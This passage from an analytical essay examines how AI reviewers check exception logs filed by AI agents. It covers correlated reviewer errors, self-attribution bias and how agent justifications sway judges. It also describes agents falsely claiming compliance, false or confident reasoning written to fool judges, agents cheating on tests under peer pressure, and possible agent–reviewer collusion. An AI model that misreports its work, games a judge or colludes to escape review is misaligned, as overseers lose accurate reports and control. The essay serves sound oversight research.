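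Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older model families. Such an agent may have already checked its reading of the emergency clause before it deleted anything, and if it still got the clause wrong, asking it again is unlikely to help.

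The benefit of checking also depended on the task. It was large for sudoku and mathematics, where a solution is often easier to check than to find, and small for factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the answerer. Reviewing exception logs probably involves both kinds of work. A reviewer can compare the amount deleted with the amount needed more easily than an agent can decide how much to delete during an outage. But to judge whether a full disk counts as a declared emergency, the reviewer has to answer the same question as the agent.

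A reviewer might accept its own model's mistakes simply because it accepts most things. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, had six models each judge the wrong answers that all six had produced, so that each model's leniency towards its own answers could be compared with its leniency in general. If several models have worked as a company's agents, the company could run the same test with log entries it already knows to be unjustified.

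### Measurements on 2026 models

The models in those studies are now old, but newer models' errors overlap at least as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a recorded correct choice. The three models, each from a different developer, were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When three of Google's Gemini models were added to the group, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so choosing models from different developers made no visible difference.

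If an agent and a reviewer each erred in 8% of cases and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the miss rate would be about 60% by the formula from the previous section. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%.

The 0.56 may be too high, though, because some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every good judge disagrees with it, and the study counts that as a shared error. Suppose 4% of the key's answers were wrong and each judge also made real errors 4% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge would then appear right about 92% of the time, and the measured correlation would be 0.46 even though the judges shared no mistakes beyond chance. Hossain and colleagues report that randomly reversing up to 10% of the key barely changed the correlation among ten older, weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third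 of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less than that of models that are nearly always right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better answer key, the majority view of 100 people on each item, and a task closer to reading a rule. Given two short texts, a model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average error correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Error rates were high, around 30%, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But exception clauses are also likely to cause trouble when people disagree about what they mean.

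Kim and colleagues' third dataset involves judgement. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. This figure has the same weakness as the 0.56. If the human rater was too harsh on a candidate, all the models would deviate in the same direction.

None of these tasks requires judging whether a rule's exception applies to an action, and none includes an agent that has an incentive to finish its work. Still, the correlations of 0.39 and above exceed the 0.3 assumed in the company's example, so the example's 37% miss rate could easily be too low.

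### Whether several reviewers help

Adding reviewers only partly makes up for shared mistakes, as the previous section explained, and Kohli's nine judges show how little it can achieve. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges who would provide the same amount of information:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)·ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation ρ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong on 9% of them, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge on one dataset and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate on the other two.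 Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

In the committee study by Li and Hai, 28 models made the same kind of decision as a reviewer, approving or rejecting items from four existing tests. The items were factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model voted on every item four times, and its votes were nearly identical. The median correlation between runs of the same model, measured on the hidden scores described in the previous section, was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run. Between models from different families, the correlation was still about 0.6, as mentioned earlier.

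Committees did improve when the rule for approving an item reflected how serious each kind of mistake is. If wrongly approving an item is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, a committee should approve only when nearly all its members do. On new items, setting the required number of approvals by the seriousness of each mistake alone reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8, so the first change produced more than four fifths of the improvement.

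For an exception log where misses are serious, this suggests sending an entry to a person if any reviewer objects. But the company could also make a single reviewer stricter by lowering its escalation threshold, which costs less than running five models. Li and Hai didn't compare the two. I expect extra reviewers to be worth the money only if they catch violations that the first reviewer scores as perfectly safe.

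Repeated readings may be more useful when the reviewer lists problems instead of voting. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that review written work for defects, separate reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their findings. A second reading could therefore add a missing fact or an overlooked command to the list, even if the model's final verdict stays the same.

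A committee of judges can be unreliable even when the average correlation between them is low. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that the judges that tended to favour a response because of its position were wrong together more often. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A company that monitored only this average would have thought its reviewers were becoming more independent.

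People may share some of these mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led both people and models to make errors, and 46 open models tended to fail on the same items. A company that sends an entry to a person gets a different kind of reader, but that person's errors may not be independent of the model's.

### When a model reviews its own action

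The agent itself is the cheapest reviewer. At the end of the session, the company could ask it whether deleting "exports-old" was justified. The model has already processed the whole conversation, so answering one more question takes little extra computation.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) tested language models for self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. This differs from self-preference, the tendency to choose one's own output over alternatives, which can be harmless if the model's output is better. Khullar and colleagues held the action fixed and changed only how the conversation presented it, so a difference in quality can't explain their results.

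The experiments used three arrangements. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a fresh conversation, as part of the user's message. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply. The paper gives the number of models as ten but names eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the newest.

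The four main datasets involved coding and the use of tools:

- Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated whether the fixes were correct. The projects' own tests supplied the right answer.
- Models wrote insecure code after reading misleading comments in a project, then rated its risk or decided whether to approve it.
- Models rated 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
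- Models handled a company's email under pressure and could leak confidential documents, then rated the risk of what they had done.

For the first dataset, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC, which measures how well ratings separate good cases from bad ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a fresh conversation the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. The ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order at first, and then 8 and 11. (These figures appear to come from fixes that GPT-5 wrote.)

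The drop occurred because the model raised its ratings of failing fixes more than its ratings of working ones. A company couldn't solve this by requiring a higher score to clear an entry, because the scores of bad entries are now closer to those of good ones.

The effect on decisions was sometimes large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Ratings were also sometimes higher when the action was the model's own, but 5 to 10 times less often.

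Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure code in a fresh conversation and attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to no one, the average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias came from the structure of the conversation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels do shift judges' ratings in both directions, so the question is still open. A company loses nothing by leaving the agent's name out of what the reviewer reads.

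Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of its code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

Testing can also easily miss the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even though the conversation presented the fixes as Sonnet's own. A developer who tested self-review on another model's output would conclude that it worked well, and would discover the bias only when the model started reviewing its own actions. In the computer-use situations, however, models rated actions more leniently when these were presented as their own, even though they hadn't produced them.

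Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in a session lasting hours is unknown. They also had few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful unprompted. The bias affects the company much as deliberate coordination between agent and reviewer would (covered in a later section), but it doesn't require such coordination.

### What a fresh context does and doesn't fix

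The company can easily avoid self-attribution bias by copying the declaration and the relevant records into a new conversation and asking for a judgement there. A reviewer that reads the log the next morning will normally work this way already. The bias could still enter through the declaration if the agent adds that it has double-checked and the exception applies. The reviewer should give that statement little weight, because it is a self-review within the same reply, the arrangement that gave the worst results.

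A model keeps the same understanding of a rule in a fresh context. If it believes that any full disk counts as a declared emergency, it will probably still believe so in a new conversation. In Li and Hai's study, the repeated votes were nearly identical even though they came from separate runs, where the model had no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

In the baseline result from Khullar and colleagues, however, the model could tell its own failing fixes from its working ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99, so it didn't repeat the mistakes it had made when writing them. That score is very high for judging code without running it, which suggests that these failures were unusually easy to spot. But the result also shows that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

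Whether a reviewer running the same model catches an unjustified exception therefore depends largely on why the agent filed it. In the research-grant run described earlier, the agent wrote down the condition for the emergency route and then used the route anyway. The same model might well reject that entry if it reviewed it with no payment to complete. If the agent had sincerely misread the condition, the model would probably misread it again during review. A log probably contains both kinds of entry, and no study has measured the proportions.

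### A different reviewer or a stronger one

The experiments by Lu and colleagues support using a reviewer from another model family. The researchers advise choosing one whose answers differ from the agent's and not letting strong reasoning models check themselves. However, the 2026 measurements found about as much overlap between leading models from different developers as between models from one developer. Li and Hai also found no clear link between model family and shared errors on bad cases after accounting for capability and task. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues' judges saw another model's reasoning and answer, and familiar reasoning may have influenced their judgments. In the other two studies, the models answered the same question separately.

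Using a much weaker reviewer is one way to get different errors, but the slightly lower miss rate isn't worth the extra false alarms. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of the leading models and those of five small open models was only 0.07. The small models were wrong on 34% of the pairs and the leading ones on 11%. If a leading model decided each case, then according to the formula, a leading model from another developer would repeat about 48% of its mistakes when checking them, and a small model about 43%. But the small model would also object to about 33% of the correct decisions, compared with 6% for the leading one. In a log of 10,000 mostly justified entries, that would mean more than 3,000 false alarms instead of about 600.

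Modest differences in accuracy matter too. If an agent wrongly accepts an exception in 10% of the situations where it doesn't apply, a reviewer with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the agent's, would miss 46% of the agent's mistakes. A reviewer with a correlation of 0.3 but an error rate of 15% would miss 47%, because the five-point difference in accuracy cancels the benefit of its greater independence.

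Evidence from other settings also favors accuracy over variety among models. Kohli's best single judge usually beat the panel. Kim and colleagues found that firms in a simulated job market hired better candidates with the latest models than with a random mixture of models, even though the latest models made more similar errors.

The most capable model overall isn't necessarily the best reviewer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at reviewing code. The agent's ability also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to catch than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own, so a reviewer from another developer isn't always the better choice.

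A company should therefore look first for a model that reviews accurately, and when two candidates are about equally good, prefer one from a different developer than the agent's. It should compare candidates by how many of the agent's past mistakes each one catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. This result already reflects the overlap between the reviewer's errors and the agent's, so the company doesn't need to estimate ρ separately. The company must repeat the test when it replaces the agent, because the new agent will make different mistakes.

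## Experiments on how justification text sways a reviewer

In each exception log entry, the agent argues for approval of its own exception. A code reviewer can ignore what an agent says about its code and read the code itself, but a reviewer of declarations can't ignore the agent's account, because the clause allows an exception only for certain reasons and the agent is the one who states them. In the last line of the "exports-old" entry, the agent argues that freeing space was the fastest way to restore service. It also reports that no engineer answered, which the company could check against its call records. If the company hid that line, the reviewer would lose this fact along with the argument.

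Experiments on model judges show that an agent's account of its work can change a verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

### The same actions with different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the agent's written reasoning. The researchers collected 800 runs of agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking a trip or filling in a form. The published rates imply that about 440 runs succeeded and 360 failed. A judge model read the task, the agent's reasoning at each step, its actions and screenshots of the pages, then decided whether the agent had succeeded. Another model rewrote the reasoning, and the judge assessed the run again. The researchers tested nine judges, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

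Some rewrites changed only the tone. Others added false claims, for example that a step had worked when it hadn't. The main measure was the share of failed runs that the judge accepted as successes, which corresponds to a reviewer's miss rate.

A more confident tone made the models accept 5 to 10 percentage points more of the failed runs, while a more deliberate tone had relatively little effect. False claims of progress raised the acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o accepted 29% of the failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% with the false claims. The rate rose by only about 7.5 points each for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. But o4-mini had accepted 6% of failed runs with the original reasoning, so the false claims more than doubled its misses.

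A judge's accuracy with the original reasoning didn't predict how well it would resist false claims. Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.1V had almost the same overall accuracy on the original runs, but false claims misled GLM-4.1V far more. A company that tests candidate reviewers only on honest entries could therefore choose one that is easily misled.

Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the result. When GPT-4o read written descriptions of the pages instead of viewing images, false claims still raised its rate of wrong acceptances by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 for images. Exception logs are text, so the 17.5-point figure is more relevant to them.

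The researchers also ran the experiment without rewriting anything. They gave 50 tasks to two agents based on GPT-5-mini, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for 500 of the 800 runs, which may make GPT-5-mini look like a better judge than it is if the two models make similar mistakes. One person checked 50 runs and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. The reported scores imply that no more than four of those 50 were successes, so the check mainly supports the labels of failed runs, which are the ones that matter for wrong acceptances.

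The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The rewrites were also designed to mislead, so they are probably more deceptive than what an ordinary agent would write. Still, agents sometimes give false accounts without being prompted to. In the rule-breaking runs that Lee and colleagues examined, about a third of the agents' final reports falsely claimed compliance.

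### How the judges went wrong

The researchers read cases in which a judge had correctly failed a run and then changed its verdict, and found four kinds of error. In one kind, the judge believed a statement that the record contradicted. For example, an agent had to find a hot-spring package starting on March 30 but clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the run after reading rewritten reasoning that claimed the agent had selected March 30. A reviewer of exception logs would make the same error if it accepted an agent's claim to have deleted 20 gigabytes when the command record showed 400.

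Judges also changed what the task required. In one case, the user asked for a house's sale price and the agent never gave one, but the judge passed the run for its analysis. A reviewer could similarly replace "declared emergency" with "serious outage", which is an easier requirement to meet.

Other judges treated a thorough effort as a finished task. An agent may deserve credit for trying three times to reach an engineer, but those attempts don't satisfy a clause that requires a manager's declaration.

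Finally, some judges accepted outside obstacles as an excuse. One agent failed to find a hotel and submitted a contact form instead, and the judge counted this as success. This error is the hardest to prevent in an exception log. A judge of web tasks can be told to ignore excuses about slow pages, but emergency clauses cover outside obstacles, so the reviewer can't dismiss a claimed outage and has to check whether it happened.

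### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy was to warn the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. For Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this reduced the rise in wrong acceptances from 7.5 points to 3. GPT-4o and the small open model Pixtral remained easier to mislead, as the rise fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral.

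A rubric, in which the judge first lists what the task requires and then checks each point, helped some judges but was less consistent. A reviewer of exceptions could likewise list the clause's conditions and check each one. This should at least make a missing condition harder to overlook, although the reviewer can still mark a condition as met because the agent says it was.

Taking a majority vote over more judgements used much more computation but helped only a little. With false claims in the reasoning, GPT-4o's wrong acceptances rose by about 93% with four votes and by about 84% with 32. (These appear to be relative increases, not percentage points.) The small improvement fits Li and Hai's finding that one model's repeated votes are nearly identical. Letting the reviewer reason for longer helped more. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced the increase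 in its wrong acceptances from about 36% to 22%.

Removing all of the agent's reasoning prevents it from misleading the judge, but most judges then recognised fewer real successes. For o4-mini, the share recognised fell by 13 points. The researchers suggest that judges often couldn't interpret an action without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

### Stricter or more discerning?

*Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly make judges stricter, so they accept fewer runs of every kind, without making them better at telling real progress from fake. In the experiment, strong warnings and the removal of reasoning reduced the number of changed verdicts by up to 30 to 40%, but recognition of real successes fell by 10 to 20 points.

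That pattern fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it for the warning. The judges gave verdicts without probabilities, so the researchers couldn't make an unwarned judge as strict as the warned one and then compare how many mistakes each made.

The published rates allow a rough check on the effect of removing the reasoning. With the original reasoning, o4-mini accepted about 353 of the 440 successes and 23 of the 360 failures. Without it, the acceptance rate for successes fell 13 points, or about 57 runs. Across the judges, the share of accepted runs that were real successes barely changed, so o4-mini probably accepted only about 4 fewer failures. A judge that had simply become stricter would reject its most doubtful cases first, and more of those should be failures. The actual effect was closer to rejecting a random sixth of the runs the judge had previously accepted. When the reasoning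 is honest, removing it seems to make a judge less discerning, which is worse than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

Removing false reasoning prevents misses. False claims would raise the number of failures o4-mini accepted from 23 to about 50, compared with 19 if it saw no reasoning.

Whether hiding the justification text is worthwhile depends on how often agents make false claims and on who reads the escalated entries. Suppose a log of 10,000 entries contains 100 unjustified ones, all with false claims. At o4-mini's rates, hiding the text would prevent about 9 misses and add about 1,300 false alarms. At the costs used earlier (10 for a review and 5,000 for a miss), the extra reviews would cost 13,000. Hiding the text would prevent losses of about 45,000 if people caught every escalated violation, but only 9,000 if they caught one in five. These figures are only illustrative because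 o4-mini's rates come from web tasks, not exception logs. They also assume that every unjustified entry contains false claims, and hiding the agents' reasons would gain much less if most of the agents were honestly mistaken.

### Persuasion without false claims

An honest argument can also sway a reviewer, particularly about what a clause means. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so competent people could reasonably decide either way. Four models, told to stay faithful to the facts, wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, combining various models with different amounts of reasoning, then decided which party should win.

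The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so a judge unaffected by argument quality would have picked each advocate about half the time. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

The study also tested one-sided arguments, which are closer to what a reviewer reads in an agent's declaration. The models first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading only an argument for the opposite result. Large proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) changed their answers in 7 to 19% of trials, and the smaller or open models in 29 to 93%. Even without an argument, the large models gave their usual answer only 89 to 97% of the time, so the argument may explain only part of their changes. These models are newer than the judges in the web experiment, and their results suggest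 that a company can avoid much of this problem by not using a small model as its reviewer.

A judge that changes its mind in response to an argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because these cases have no agreed right answer and a good judge should listen. Suttle and Lillis therefore tried to find out whether the legal content or the presentation persuaded the judge models. They had a model argue against itself and gave only one side the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins, so content seems to matter somewhat. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their judgments are a weak standard of comparison.

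Longer text can persuade a model even when the added text carries no information. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to change one another's answers to exam questions and opinions on disputed claims. In one comparison, persuaders succeeded 46% of the time without their reasoning and 66% with it. When text of the same length but with no information replaced the reasoning, they still succeeded 62% of the time. Content also mattered, since using reasoning from a different model lowered the rate to 32%.

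Zhao and colleagues also found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on factual questions. Whether a full disk counts as an emergency is partly a matter of opinion unless the company has defined "emergency". A company could make the reviewer harder to persuade by defining its terms and limiting the reason field to a sentence or two. An agent with a complicated case could still cite supporting records.

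### What two working reviewers read

The two approval reviewers described earlier treat the agent's text differently. Anthropic gives its Claude Code reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, including the descriptions attached to commands, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes all tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

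Anthropic tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool outputs, and the reviewer did worse on a test set of 52 real overeager actions, ones that went beyond what the user had authorised. This is the most direct evidence from a working reviewer that more text can make reviews worse, but the test set is small. The published comparison added both kinds of text together, so it doesn't show whether the agent's arguments caused the drop. Anthropic suggests the reviewer may do better with a shorter transcript because it is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

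A version of the reviewer that read only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The reviewer needs the user's messages to determine what the user authorised.

Anthropic accepts that its reviewer can't always determine where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. In the "exports-old" case, this design would show the reviewer the deletion command but not the disk-full error or the list of files. The reviewer could assess whether anyone had authorised the deletion, but not whether the facts met the emergency clause.

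Agent-written text can also reach the reviewer when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when the agent hands it over. An exception log needs a similar precaution if one agent can declare an emergency and another can cite that declaration as its authority.

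OpenAI gives its Codex reviewer more context: the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as reading a file, though it rarely does. For "exports-old", it could see the disk-full error and perhaps look inside the directory before the deletion. But the added context also means that the agent's messages and hostile text in a tool's output can influence it.

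Neither reviewer reads the agent's hidden reasoning, which can contain admissions as well as excuses. In the research-grant run, the agent's note on the emergency route would have exposed a violation that its final report concealed. Anthropic treats monitoring reasoning as a separate and complementary check. For an exception log, this suggests using the agent's reasoning to look for contradictions with its declaration, but not to justify the exception.

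The companies' published miss rates, covered in a later section, can't show which choice is better because the two reviewers check different actions. Claude Code's reviewer checks most shell commands, while Codex's checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox (the restricted area where the agent normally works).

### Showing the reviewer what the action did

Both designs select from text that already exists. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, argue that this can't be enough when the text lacks the deciding fact, such as the current state of a database. They review judges that look for such facts themselves and compare five of them on common benchmarks. The gains were uneven, but the benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers, not the ability to find evidence.

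In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that automatically gives an approver model evidence about each proposed command. Caper runs the command in an isolated container with no network access and holds back the result. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. The approver model then reads a short report of these effects. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

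One of their tests bears directly on the difference between strictness and discernment. In 102 dangerous tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that had only become stricter would block both. The same approver model gave these results:

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
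|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the observed effects, reading more of the dialogue made the approver stricter, so it prevented more harm but also blocked more of the harmless twins. Asking a model to predict the effects also led to more harmless twins being blocked. With the observed effects, the approver missed less harm and blocked fewer harmless twins. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command without having read the code that deleted the tables.

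A less capable approver benefited less from the report, and the good evidence didn't make up for its weakness. With the report, it blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The last row of the table shows that the approver did best when it read no dialogue. One of the 102 tasks ended in harm, compared with eight when it also read the dialogue. The dialogue may have made some of the damage look authorised, but Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so the gap could be partly chance. The tasks also favour leaving out the dialogue, because nobody had asked for the damage in any of them and the approver could recognise it without knowing the request. An approver couldn't tell from a report of the effects alone whether deleting "exports-old" was permitted, because that depends on the clause and the situation.

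The evidence also has to reach someone other than the agent. Another system in the study, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes and let it undo them. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

A company could use the same idea for reviews after the fact. If its storage system had saved a list of the files in "exports-old" before the deletion, the reviewer could check the next morning whether they were temporary. The system would have to save the list automatically, because an agent that believes the files are temporary has little reason to keep one. The reviewer would still need other records to confirm that there was an emergency. Trial runs are also limited because the system can't undo effects outside the container, such as a payment or an email.

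### Evidence before the stated reason

These results suggest reviewing each entry in two steps. The reviewer first reads the rule, the action and the records, but not the agent's justification, and notes which of the clause's conditions the records confirm, which they contradict and which they leave open. It then reads the justification and decides whether anything should change.

None of these studies tested that sequence. The closest is the comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which the approver read the effects and the dialogue together. Their result supports giving the reviewer good records, but it doesn't show that the order of reading matters.

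Whether the two steps help depends on how the company combines them. Suppose the evidence step clears the entries that the records clearly support and passes the rest to the reason step. If a convincing reason is enough to clear an entry there, the reviewer will miss everything it would miss in an ordinary review, plus anything the evidence step wrongly clears. If an entry has to pass both steps, the reviewer will miss less but raise many more false alarms, because some justified exceptions depend on facts that only the agent has mentioned.

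Under a better rule, the reviewer would use the agent's reason to decide which evidence to check, but wouldn't count the reason itself as evidence. If the agent wrote "No engineer answered," the reviewer would check the call records. "Freeing space was the fastest way" would change nothing, because the clause doesn't make an exception for the fastest option. If the reason offers a new interpretation of the clause, no record can show whether that interpretation is right, so a person should review the entry unless the company has already ruled on it. This rule would still produce false alarms when the agent is telling the truth and no record exists, though the company could reduce them by keeping better records.

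The evidence step and the reason step should probably run in separate conversations. In another part of the legal study, Suttle and Lillis showed models their own earlier decision and then the argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55 to 66% of trials, compared with 11 to 18% when it saw the argument without its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when it saw its earlier decision. If a company's model behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the reason step to the same conversation could therefore make the reviewer easier to persuade. The company could avoid this by saving the result of the evidence step and running the reason step in a new conversation that contains the records but not the earlier verdict.

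Saving the first result also produces a list of the entries that the reviewer cleared only after reading the reason. People could audit a sample of these. If unjustified exceptions are much more common there than among the other cleared entries, the reasons are probably persuading the reviewer more than informing it.

The company could also test the arrangement before using it. It would take past entries whose correct answers it knows and write two versions of the reason for each, with the same facts but one worded plainly and the other confidently. The same model would then review each entry from the evidence alone, with everything shown at once, and in two steps. Any consistent difference between the verdicts on the two versions would have to come from the wording.

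## Collusion between agents and reviewers

Suppose the reviewer clears the deletion of "exports-old" and someone later discovers that the exception never applied. The log contains the agent's claim and the reviewer's acceptance of it, and at least three explanations fit.

The two models may have made the same honest mistake, such as believing that any full disk counts as a declared emergency. Or the reviewer may have understood the clause but judged the entry leniently because it came from a familiar author. Self-attribution bias, where the reviewer is itself the author, has a similar effect. The models may also have colluded, which requires that both knew the deletion broke the rule and acted together so that no person would find out.

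Khullar and colleagues warn that a failure that looks like collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that people would reject. The models in their experiments under-reported the risks of their own actions, even though they were very unlikely to be scheming.

To separate the explanations, the company would have to change one thing at a time and see whether the verdict changes. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

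| Test | Same honest mistake | Leniency towards the author | Coordinated concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the clause covers such a case, without mentioning any agent | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Submit the same facts as a stranger's entry, in different words | Clears | Escalates | Probably escalates |
| Tell the reviewer that people will check every entry | Clears | Probably clears | Escalates |

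These predictions aren't certain, because a reviewer capable of concealment might recognise the tests and answer as an honest one would. A clean result therefore wouldn't rule out collusion, though a suspicious pattern would still be informative.

### The argument for concern

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes collusion as secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. Collusion can be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when they don't. Firms that fix prices have to overcome their rivalry first, but the report points out that AI systems may have none, because their interests may already coincide in a way that harms people.

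An agent and a reviewer that share weights or training could collude without agreeing to. If their training produced an unwanted aim, such as finishing tasks whatever the rules say, both would probably have it. The agent could then break a rule to finish a task, and the reviewer could approve the exception for the same reason.

Agents and reviewers can also communicate, since a declaration is a message from the agent to the reviewer. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* suggests how much a single message can affect an agent's behavior. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not pass honestly. A scripted teammate then said that it had cheated, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases when the teammate was silent, 98% when it said it had cheated and 45% when it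 said it had reported the problem. Across all seven models, the teammate's admission of cheating raised the rate only from 63% to 66%, partly because four of the models almost always or never cheated anyway.

The teammate's excuse that everyone cheats on such tests also spread. Of the agents that cheated after reading or being sent this message, 13.7% called cheating normal, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm", although their only evidence was one teammate's claim. A declaration that other agents always handle full disks this way might influence a reviewer similarly, though this experiment included no reviewers.

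Repeated review could make such influence persist. If the reviewer can look up past decisions, an exception it wrongly cleared in March may serve as a precedent in April. An agent that learns from rejections may also learn which reasons the reviewer accepts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted automatic pricing software. The report describes this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude without being told to.

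### The argument against

Most review systems lack the conditions in which such habits develop. The pricing software kept adjusting to its market, but a reviewer that reads each entry in a new conversation doesn't remember the agent and gains nothing from helping it. A company could accidentally create those conditions by adding a memory or by training on the reviewer's past verdicts.

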